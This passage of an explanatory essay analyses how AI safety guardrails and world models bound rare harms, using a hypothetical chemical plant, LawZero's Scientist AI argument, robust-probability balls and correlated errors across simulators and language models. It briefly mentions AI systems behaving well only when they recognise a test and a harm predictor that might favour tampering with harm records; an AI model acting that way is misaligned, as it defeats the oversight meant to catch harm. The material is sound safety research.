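The condition on α follows from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. The posterior therefore stays above α, and the combined posterior in the definition cannot exceed 1.

### The plant after 2,000 quiet days

Suppose the guardrail considers two theories, the plant's world model and a maintenance theory, which adds the maintenance error at its true rate. The maintenance theory is correct, and has a prior of 0.2. The plant has run for 2,000 days, about five and a half years, without a release. The two theories agree about everything else in the records, so only the lack of releases affects the odds between them. It multiplies the odds for the world model by

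(1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁰⁰ / (1 − 1.01 × 10⁻⁴)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.22.

The evidence has favoured the wrong theory only slightly, because the real plant had an 82% chance of getting through those days without a release. The maintenance theory's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.17.

With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The maintenance theory easily stays in the set, and the bound equals its release probability of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ a day, which is also the plant's real release probability. Averaging the two theories by their posteriors would have given 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times too low. The bound would fail if the maintenance theory dropped out of the set, but that would take about 88 years without a release. The real plant has about a 4% chance of going that long, which is within the 5% risk of failure that δ allows.

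Suppose that nobody thought of maintenance errors, so the maintenance theory has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, so the posterior is zero too. The bound is then 10⁻⁶ for every choice of α, and it stays there for as long as the plant has no release. With the same data and the same rule, the bound is 101 times lower than before because one theory is missing from the list.

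Even with the right theory on the list, somebody has to choose α, and the condition on α depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody can look up without knowing which theory is true. A cautious user would make α very small, but this includes more pessimistic theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

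In the plant example, the bound can be about 15 times the real release probability. Suppose the list contains theories that differ only in how often an error outside the world model causes a release. Each has the same small prior as the true theory, the world model has nearly all the remaining prior probability, and α is just below 0.05 times that small prior. A theory then stays in the set unless 2,000 quiet days had less than a 5% chance under it. The set therefore includes release probabilities of up to about 0.0015 a day, which becomes the bound. An engineer with no world model could get the same figure by counting the quiet days.

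### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. There were ten arms, and the agent knew which of ten features each arm had, but not which features earned a reward. The reward for choosing an arm was the number of reward-earning features that the arm had, plus random noise. The agent started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible sets of reward-earning features and favoured arms that it expected to give high rewards.

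If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. This put reward in conflict with safety, since the arms that tended to give the highest rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode also ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared guardrails that blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit C.

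| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions when C is small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No explosions for small C, frequent explosions for larger C |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent explosions |
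| Highest in the plausible set, α near 0 | Almost everything rejected, with few explosions and little reward |
| Probability under the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as cautious as the plausible set with low α |

For intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even perfect knowledge did not help much at C = 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion.

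The theory guarantees that the plausible set's estimate is at or above the true probability at least 1 − α/(prior of the truth) of the time. The prior here is 1/1,024, so the theory guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001. For larger α, the estimates were too high far more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with large α usually underestimated it.

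The agent's 1,024 theories always included the true one. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how cautious the rules are in that case, but it could not test what happens when the true theory is missing.

### Realizability

Both forms of the harm bound assume realizability, which means that the true description of the world is among the theories the learner considers and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues remark that the i.i.d. convergence result can be adapted if the true description is not among the theories. The posterior then concentrates on whichever theories have the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If two are equally close, the posterior may never settle on one. For example, if a coin is fair and the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, the posterior will swing back and forth between them forever.

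Ending up with the closest available theory may sound almost as good as having the true one. For rare harm it can be much worse, because relative entropy is an average over all the data, and nearly all the data come from ordinary days. Suppose the plant's records include disturbances and maintenance errors, and that only two theories are available:

| | Theory A | Theory B | Real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
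| Days with a disturbance | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Days with a maintenance error | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Release probability per day | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Relative entropy from the truth, per day | 0.00036 | 0.00094 | 0 |

Theory B is almost exactly right about releases, but it slightly overstates how common disturbances are. Theory A's probability for the maintenance error is 100 times too low, but it is otherwise correct. A is much closer to the truth in relative entropy, so the posterior converges on A, whose release probability is about 50 times too low. In the long run B's posterior falls below any fixed α, so taking the most pessimistic plausible theory no longer helps.

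Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, give the general reason. Relative entropy is the mean of the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable an outcome is under one distribution than under another. Limiting this mean is enough to limit the error in ordinary averages, but they argue that for rare events one has to control all the moments of the ratio, including those that depend on its most extreme values. They illustrate the practical difficulty with the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries. Very few failed unusually early or late, so there is little data on the part of the distribution that determines the chance of an early failure.

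Data can also fail to separate the truth from a rival that is on the list. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what they count as harm: one counts harm that occurs, and the other counts harm that somebody records. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well. If it fails, the data will favour the theory about records, since the learner sees only records. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail has a chance of blocking the first attempt to tamper.

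### What LawZero's safety argument assumes

The 2026 safety argument for LawZero's Scientist AI explicitly requires realizability. At least one of the causal models the learner considers must be correct, and every model it considers must have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that their language for expressing models is general. It includes ordinary prose, mathematics and computer code of any length, so any known scientific theory could be written in it.

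This is a much stronger defence than anyone could give for a short list of theories. A class that broad includes the maintenance error even if nobody has thought of it. But the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory. If the maintenance error takes 20 extra bits to describe, its prior is roughly a million times smaller, and α would have to shrink by the same factor for the plausible-set bound to cover it. Realizability alone therefore does not provide a useful bound. The 2024 paper also says that a full theory of the data will generally be too large to compute with, and proposes looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as cautious stories about what could go wrong.

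The LawZero argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that, as the dataset grows, it comes to contain as much information about the causal structure of the world as all observable facts together. The second is that every future event works by a mechanism that some past event shares. The maintenance error satisfies the second assumption, since it has been possible all along. But a finite dataset may contain no trace of a mechanism that operated in the past, and 2,000 days of plant records probably contain no trace of this one.

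Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. Even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, they would still have to assume what they call guardrail adequacy, which means that the guardrail keeps the total added risk over the whole deployment within the limit. Checking each answer separately does not establish this, because many individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. They say that somebody must check or assume guardrail adequacy for each harm and each deployment.

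Their guardrail also uses the posterior probability of harm, which averages over theories, rather than the highest probability given by any theory in a plausible set. In the plant with two theories, that average is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the guardrail would let the controller run if it used the average, but would stop it if it used the highest probability.

### The worst case close to a model

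The other way to add uncertainty is to start from one reference distribution and consider every distribution within a certain distance of it. These distributions form a ball, and the maximum distance is its radius. The bound is the highest harm probability of any distribution in the ball. This method requires no list of theories or priors.

Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, measure how far apart two distributions are with the 2-Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one finds the way of turning one distribution into the other that minimises the average squared distance the probability moves, then takes the square root of that average. Their reference is a normal distribution, and the rare event is a region whose nearest point is at distance r from the centre. As r grows, the event's probability under the reference falls roughly as e^(−r²/2).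 Ahn and colleagues prove that its worst-case probability, among all distributions within distance ρ of the reference, falls no faster than about ρ²/r².

Under a standard normal reference distribution, the probability of exceeding 5 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but a ball of radius 0.1 around it contains a distribution for which the probability is about 0.0027, more than 9,000 times higher. Moving the 0.27% of outcomes above 2.79 out to 5 produces this distribution. None of them moves by more than 2.21, and so few move that the mean squared distance across all outcomes is only 0.01, the square of the radius. Shifting the whole distribution to the right by 0.1 gives the same mean squared distance but raises the probability only to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

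The worst case equals the reference probability of a larger event, here exceeding 2.79 instead of 5. Estimating it is therefore another rare-event problem, and Ahn and colleagues designed an importance sampling method whose relative error shrinks as the event gets rarer. In a two-dimensional test with a radius of 0.001, they used ten million samples to estimate a worst case of 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ to within 0.04%. They chose that radius themselves, because the method computes the worst case for a given radius and provides no way to find the right one.

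### Balls based on relative entropy

Relative entropy can also define a ball. Unlike a Wasserstein ball, which includes distributions that give probability to outcomes the reference never produces, this ball includes only distributions that reweight outcomes the reference already produces. If the reference gives an event zero probability, any distribution that gives it more is infinitely far away in relative entropy, so the event's worst-case probability is zero for every finite radius.

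The two kinds of ball do not differ mainly in how fast the worst case falls. The table compares them for a standard normal variable, with each ball just large enough to include the distribution shifted by 0.1.

| Event | Reference probability | Wasserstein worst case | Relative-entropy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
| Exceeds 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.00025 | 0.0001 |

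Both worst-case probabilities fall much more slowly than the reference probability. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, derive what each depends on. For heavy-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rarer only slowly, the Wasserstein worst case far out in the tail depends on the radius and the distance measure, but not on the tail of the reference. The relative-entropy worst case does depend on the reference's probability p for the event, and for very small p it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/p).

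At the plant, a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.01 around the model's release probability of 10⁻⁶ gives a worst-case probability of about 0.0016 a day. If the model's probability were 10⁻⁹, the worst case would only fall to about 0.0008. But if the model had no way to produce a release at all, the worst case would be zero. The method can therefore allow for a small error in a nonzero probability, but not for a missing mechanism.

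In the plant's model, a release always follows a disturbance, but the maintenance error causes releases without one. If an analyst applies relative entropy to complete records of each day, the real plant is therefore infinitely far from the model, and no relative-entropy ball around the model contains it. The worst-case probability of 0.0016 happens to exceed the real one, although the method does not account for the maintenance error.

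*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that the choice of distance also determines how heavy the tails can be. Around a normal distribution, a relative-entropy ball contains some distributions with much heavier tails. In a ball based on polynomial divergence, another common measure, no distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution with slightly larger variance. When the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, even a tiny relative-entropy ball can contain distributions with an infinite mean, which makes the worst-case expected loss infinite and therefore uninformative.

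A smaller radius does not solve this. Kruse and colleagues prove that, for the measures they study, a small ball contains the same kinds of tail as a large one. Shrinking the ball only reduces how much probability a heavier tail can have. They also point out that limited data can rarely distinguish one kind of heavy tail from another. So we cannot conclude from a good fit to ordinary observations that the dangerous alternatives are outside the ball.

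### Where the radius comes from

The plant example shows how the worst-case release probability depends on the radius. Let the distance between two days be 1 if exactly one of them has a release, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case release probability over a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the model is then 10⁻⁶ + ρ².

| Radius | Worst-case release probability per day |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
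| 0.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |

A radius of 0.01 gives exactly the real probability, but choosing it would require already knowing that causes outside the model produce a release on one day in 10,000. With a radius of 0.001, the guardrail would rely on a figure 50 times too low, and with 0.1, it would probably never let the plant run. In the last two rows, almost the whole bound comes from the radius, so the model's own estimate of 10⁻⁶ hardly matters.

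Running more simulations can't determine the radius, for the same reason that it can't validate the model. Birrell and colleagues say that which alternatives to include is a modelling choice, and they treat each set of alternatives as a stress test. The method is useful as a stress test because an engineer can find out how large an error would take the release probability past the guardrail's threshold, and then ask whether an error of that size is believable.

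To turn the stress test into a bound on the real probability, the engineer needs evidence from outside the model, such as the 2,000 quiet days. That record would be unlikely if the release probability were above about 0.0015 a day, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.04. That radius is defensible, but it gives the same bound as counting days. To justify a bound below that, the engineer would need other evidence about how often something outside the model goes wrong.

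### The reply that every safety argument rests on assumptions

Defenders of world models can fairly answer that these problems are not unique to world models. As mentioned earlier, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing rests on assumptions too, since a system that can recognize a test may behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues also think developers should assume that inputs will change over time, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

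The reply is right about testing. A guardrail with a doubtful world model may well be safer than no guardrail, and a weakness shared by every alternative is not a reason to reject a method. The reply's claim about explicitness is stronger, because people can dispute an assumption once they can see it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components. If each fails with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose an engineer at the plant uses this argument for the alarm and the relief system. Each is out of action on at most one day in 1,000, so the engineer concludes that both are out on at most one day in a million. But the maintenance error disables both on one day in 10,000, so the engineer's bound is too low by a factor of 100. Because the argument explicitly assumes independence, a reviewer can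 ask what might disable both systems at once, and someone who has worked in maintenance could probably answer.

The reply is weaker for learned models, which Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect to be necessary in many settings. A neural network trained on plant records might treat the two failures as independent, and a reviewer would have no written assumption to question. The assumption would affect the harm probability just as much, but people would have to discover it by comparing the network's results with something other than the network.

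## Checking against an independent simulator

An independent simulator is a second model whose errors should not coincide with those of the first. Its builders may have included facts about plants that the plant's world model lacks, so checking the world model against it can change the odds that the world model is adequate, which more runs of the world model could not do.

### Comparing two simulators of the plant

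Suppose the plant's owner hires a second team of engineers to build an accident simulator. They have not seen the world model, and they work from inspection and repair records across the industry instead of this plant's logs. The two teams should not communicate until each has written down an estimate. A team that knows the other's estimate will probably keep looking for bugs until its own is similar, and then stop.

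The two teams first have to agree on what counts as the harm event. If one team counts any gas that leaves the relief stack and the other counts only gas that reaches the fence, their figures can differ by a large factor even if neither model has an error. They also need to simulate the same controller under the same mix of operating conditions.

Each team then estimates the daily probability of a release. The world model gives 10⁻⁶. The second simulator includes the maintenance error at its true rate, so its model probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The analyst should include some plain simulation, because splitting on the world model's four levels would miss the maintenance days in the second simulator too. If each estimate has a relative error of 10%, their ratio has a relative error of about 14%, which could easily explain a ratio of 1.2 but not the ratio of 101 here.

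The next step is to replay each simulator's harmful runs in the other. The analyst sets the other simulator to the same starting state, feeds it the same outside events, and checks how probable it makes those events and whether a release follows. The world model's releases all begin with a disturbance, and the second simulator handles them in much the same way. But about 99% of the second simulator's releases begin with a maintenance error, and the world model has no input for one. The analyst can still switch off the world model's alarm and relief system by hand. If gas then escapes in the world model too, the simulators match in what follows the error and differ only in whether it ever happens.

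The remaining question is whether one maintenance job can disable both of the plant's systems. Neither program contains the answer, so someone has to check the procedures and repair records.

Replaying runs is worthwhile even when the totals match. Suppose the second simulator had also given 10⁻⁶, but with every release caused by a corroded pipe. The two figures would agree even though each model left out the other's route. If both routes were real, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁶.

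### How much agreement is worth

A large disagreement proves that at least one of the models is wrong, since the same event under the same conditions can't have two probabilities. It doesn't show which one. Agreement is harder to interpret because, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2018) points out, a result common to several models may come from an error they share and reflect nothing about the real world.

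Suppose some mechanism contributes heavily to the real probability, and each of two models misses it with probability q. Let X be 1 if the first model misses it and 0 otherwise, and define Y in the same way for the second. Each has variance q(1 − q). If the correlation between X and Y is r, their covariance is r q(1 − q), and

P(both miss) = q² + r q(1 − q).

Dividing by q gives the probability that the second model misses what the first has missed, which is q + r(1 − q). With q = 0.2:

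| Correlation r | Both miss | Exactly one misses | Second misses what the first missed | First misses, given that the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 68% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the comparison always exposes a mechanism that only one model includes. Before the comparison, the world model has a 20% chance of missing the mechanism. Agreement with a fully independent simulator lowers this to 6%. With a correlation of 0.6, agreement lowers it only to 16%, so an engineer who treated the two models as independent would be much too confident.

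The correlation can be high even if the two teams work separately, because some mechanisms are harder to think of than others. Suppose four in five mechanisms are obvious, and a team misses each of these with probability 0.05, while the rest are obscure, and a team misses each with probability 0.8. A team's average probability of missing a mechanism is still 0.2, but both teams miss a randomly chosen mechanism with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13, which gives a correlation of about 0.56.

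No one seems to have measured r for simulators of catastrophes. The closest evidence comes from software, climate models and language models, where researchers could see the errors.

### Independently written programs

N-version programming means having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority output. Its supporters expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

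Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

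Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

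About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults closely resembled a missing mechanism. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry, and did not think that any of the common faults they had examined came from the specification.

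Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and several former students objected that the programming had been too casual and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment at UCLA with six programs, in which only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, since faults that look unrelated can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA papers reported no test for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were dependent. This settles the argument about independence fairly well, but it leaves open whether a better process would lower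 the correlation, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

More important for simulators, the critics also point out that two programs can fail on the same input and give different wrong outputs, which makes the disagreement visible. Two simulators that are wrong in different ways will also disagree, giving the analyst something to trace. But if both leave out the maintenance error, both give 10⁻⁶, and the comparison does not reveal the omission.

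Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. More than half of these never failed on the million inputs, including every one from OpenAI's Codex. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the company often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

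Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took majority votes within every possible group of three programs, which removed mistakes made by only one program in the group but not those that two shared. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times.

For rare harm, it matters how correlated failures are in unusual conditions, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the correlation is no lower there than in ordinary conditions. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Part of this rise may be due to there being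 about twice as many edge-case tests, which makes the same correlation easier to detect. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

None of these experiments involved failures as rare as a toxic release. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Checking that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would require observing billions of runs.

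### Shared ancestry among climate models

Climate scientists have compared models from different institutions for decades, and those models are much larger than the anti-missile program. They are also much less separate than you would expect from their names, because modelling centres often copy an existing model and develop it under a new name. New Zealand's Earth system model, for example, focuses on the Southern Ocean but shares its development with British models.

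*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) reconstructs the ancestry of 167 models from published papers and the modelling centres' own documents. The published version (Kuma et al., 2023) identifies 12 main families and finds that models from the same family often have similar climate properties. *Common errors in the regional atmospheric circulation* (Brands) also finds comparatively strong correlations between the error patterns of models with similar atmospheric components. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) estimated from such similarities that 24 models were equivalent to about eight independent ones.

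The 24 models amount to eight independent checks, not 24, but eight is still much better than one. According to RealClimate, the average of all the models generally matches observations better than any single model, so some of their errors must cancel.

An analyst can't reliably work out the models' ancestry from their results either. Kuma and colleagues explain that two models may give similar output because they share code or because both are close to the truth. They cite an experiment in which researchers generated a set of hydrological models with known ancestry and could not fully recover it from the output. In the plant's case, the analyst therefore has to ask the second team where its code, failure rates and training data came from.

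### Common errors of language models

For a harm predictor that learns from text, like LawZero's, the second simulator could be another company's language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

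Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, even if they share no training. This explains part of the overlap, but the comparison is still unreliable because two models that make the same mistake will agree, whatever caused it.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. Better models may therefore be worse checks on each other. If q fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while r rose from 0.6 to 0.8, both models would miss a mechanism 8% of the time instead of 14%, but the second would now miss 82% of the mechanisms the first missed. When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

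Confidence may not help identify these mistakes. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently repeated their shared wrong answers when asked again.

Forecasts are closer to harm probabilities than multiple-choice answers are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Because every model faces the same outcome, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were independent. If half of the events happened, two forecasters whose answers varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86. The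 0.77 therefore should not go into the formula for r.

### Choosing the second simulator

The evidence suggests asking what a second simulator has in common with the first, though it does not give a value of r for the plant. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), says that a model used to evaluate a system is good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system and covers the relevant conditions. Suppose the plant's world model is a neural network trained on the plant's own records.

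| Second simulator | What it shares with the world model | Does it include the maintenance error? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based code | Little data, but often the same list of equipment and the same picture of normal operation | Only if somebody programs it in |
| Expert fault tree | Perhaps the same incident reports and failure rates | Quite likely, if someone from maintenance helps to draw it |
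| Learned model, same records | The data and probably the training method | Probably not |
| Learned model, other plants' records | The training method and perhaps some public data | Perhaps, if another plant has had one |

Although physics-based code looks like the most independent choice, its omissions about people would not be independent of the world model's. It computes pressure, temperature and flow from equations, so a fault in the plant's sensors or records need not affect it, and its errors about pressure would be nearly independent of the world model's. Its builders can also state the conditions under which the equations hold, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalizes. But equations of fluid flow don't represent a mechanic disabling two safety systems. The code could therefore reproduce the world model's disturbance route almost exactly and agree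 on 10⁻⁶ without accounting for the mechanic.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. It is a crude simulator, usually with little detail about how the pressure changes from minute to minute. But drawing one forces people to ask what else could cause a release, which running a neural network or a physics code does not do by itself. A fault tree has no day-long runs to replay, so the analyst instead imposes each combination of failures on the world model and sees what happens.

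The fault tree is probably the best single choice for finding missing mechanisms. Physics-based code can then work out the consequences of the mechanisms the experts list. A second neural network trained on the same data is the easiest option, but its agreement provides the weakest evidence. It can still catch chance training errors that affect only one of the networks.

### Learned emulators that steer a physics model

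Emulators learn to imitate a slower simulator and need much less computation to simulate rare events. Some researchers take an event's probability directly from the emulator. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) does this for extreme temperatures in a climate emulator, and *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) does it for the formation of tropical cyclones. The first paper checks its estimates against plain sampling, which verifies only the computation. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) warns that emulators often lose statistical accuracy over the long periods that rare events require, and that this problem persists in weather and climate despite heavy investment.

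In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) use an emulator only to guide sampling from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. They wanted the probability of extreme week-long heat waves over France and the American Midwest in PlaSim. Their rare-event method copies promising runs and ends unpromising ones, so it needs a score to rank them. The usual score is the current temperature, which is a poor predictor of a heat wave that is still weeks away. So they trained the emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output and used its forecasts as the score.

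The experiment begins with 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. Every five days, the emulator makes 100 quick forecasts from the current state of each run to the first week of August, and the average forecast temperature becomes that run's score. In the later rounds, once the runs have drifted apart, the algorithm tends to copy runs with high scores and end runs with low ones. Each surviving run carries a weight that corrects for this selection. PlaSim computes all the weather in these runs, and the probability comes from their weights.

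PlaSim needs little enough computing that Lancelin and colleagues could check the estimates from their steered runs against 50,000 plain runs. The 400 steered runs were accurate for heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while 400 plain runs were accurate only to about one in 50 years. With the usual score, the estimates levelled off for return times beyond about 100 years, which falsely suggested that heat waves could get no hotter. For events expected once in 10,000 years, steering produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as plain simulation, but it improved the precision of the probability much less for France.

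Even with 50,000 simulated summers, the emulator on its own gave the wrong frequency for heat waves that occur once a decade. For France, it was correct for heat waves that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross PlaSim's there. A comparison at that point alone would have shown excellent agreement between the two models.

This arrangement removes one source of circularity, because the emulator is no longer used to validate its own extremes. If its forecasts are poor, the algorithm copies the wrong runs and the estimate becomes noisier, but the weights remain correct and the estimate still converges on PlaSim's probability as the number of runs grows.

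With a limited number of runs, bad steering can still cause the estimate to miss a mechanism. Suppose the plant's world model steered the second team's simulator. On a day with a maintenance error, the model would detect no disturbance and forecast no release, so the algorithm would probably end the run before the gas escaped. Most repeats would then give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, as with the importance sampler that kept maintenance errors rare. Leaving a good share of the runs unsteered is a sensible precaution.

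However good the steering is, the result is the probability of a heat wave in PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues say that their work does not address how faithfully PlaSim's rare events represent the real world. The emulator learned about weather only from PlaSim data, so using it to check PlaSim's realism would still be circular.

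## Checking against real data on precursors

Two simulators can both leave out the maintenance error, but it still happens at the real plant, so it makes sense to look for it in the plant's records. Releases are so rare that there are hardly any to count, but smaller events are much more common. Engineers call an observable event a precursor if it lies on a path to the harm and happens more often than the harm does. A pressure alarm is a precursor of a release, and so is a relief valve that an inspector finds stuck.

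The intermediate events in multilevel splitting are candidate precursors, because people can often observe them in the real system too. Each probability that splitting multiplies is then a separate prediction about the world, and real data can test the early ones even if the harm has never happened.

### Testing the plant's model step by step

Before anyone looks at the data, the analyst must write down which precursors to count, exactly what qualifies as each one, and how many the model predicts. An analyst who sets the minimum size of a "disturbance" after seeing the records can probably find one that makes the model look right. The test also needs held-out data, meaning real observations that nobody used to build, train or tune the model. A neural network trained on the plant's records will usually reproduce their disturbance rate, so a match with those same records is weak evidence.

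The analyst then compares the counts one step at a time, because comparing only the number of alarms could hide errors that cancel. If disturbances were half as common as the model predicts but twice as likely to set off the alarm, the model would still predict the right number of alarms. Finally, the analyst marks which probabilities have been tested against data and which still depend on the model alone.

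Suppose the developers kept the plant's 2,000 quiet days out of the training data. The model makes these predictions for them:

| Step | Probability, given the step before | Expected count in 2,000 days | Counts that would fit the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 0.05 | 100 | 81 to 119 | Tested |
| Pressure over the alarm limit | 0.05 | 5 | 1 to 10 | Tested, but weakly |
| Relief system engaged | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 or 1 | Rests on the model |
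| Toxic release | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | Rests on the model |

Suppose the records show 100 disturbances, five alarms and nothing worse. With 95% confidence, the real disturbance rate is between about 4% and 6%, which is a good result for the model. The probability that a disturbance leads to an alarm is much less certain, since five alarms in 100 disturbances are consistent with anything from 1.6% to 11%. The model's estimate of 5% passes this test, but the test is easy to pass. If the real probability were 10%, the number of alarms would still fall within the range expected at 5% more often than not.

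The data give almost no support to the model's probabilities for the later steps. Five alarms without a relief activation are compatible with any probability up to 45% for that step, over ten times the model's 4%, and there are no data on the final step. So the data support the product of the first two probabilities, 0.0025, but the remaining factor of 0.04 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁴ still comes only from the model. An engineer who didn't trust that factor would have to assume 45% for the relief step and 100% for the last one, which gives about 0.0011 a day. That is hardly better than the 0.0015 obtained by counting quiet days without a model.

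The maintenance error is a separate problem. It had an 82% chance of never occurring in the 2,000 days, and models with and without it make the same predictions about disturbances and alarms. Passing the test therefore doesn't change how likely one model is relative to the other, however many alarms the analyst counts.

### The rule of three

If the plant runs for n days without a release, an engineer can exclude any daily release probability above about 3/n with 95% confidence. This result is called the rule of three. If a release has probability p each day, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

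| Daily probability to exclude | Clean days needed | One plant | 100 similar plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 1 month |
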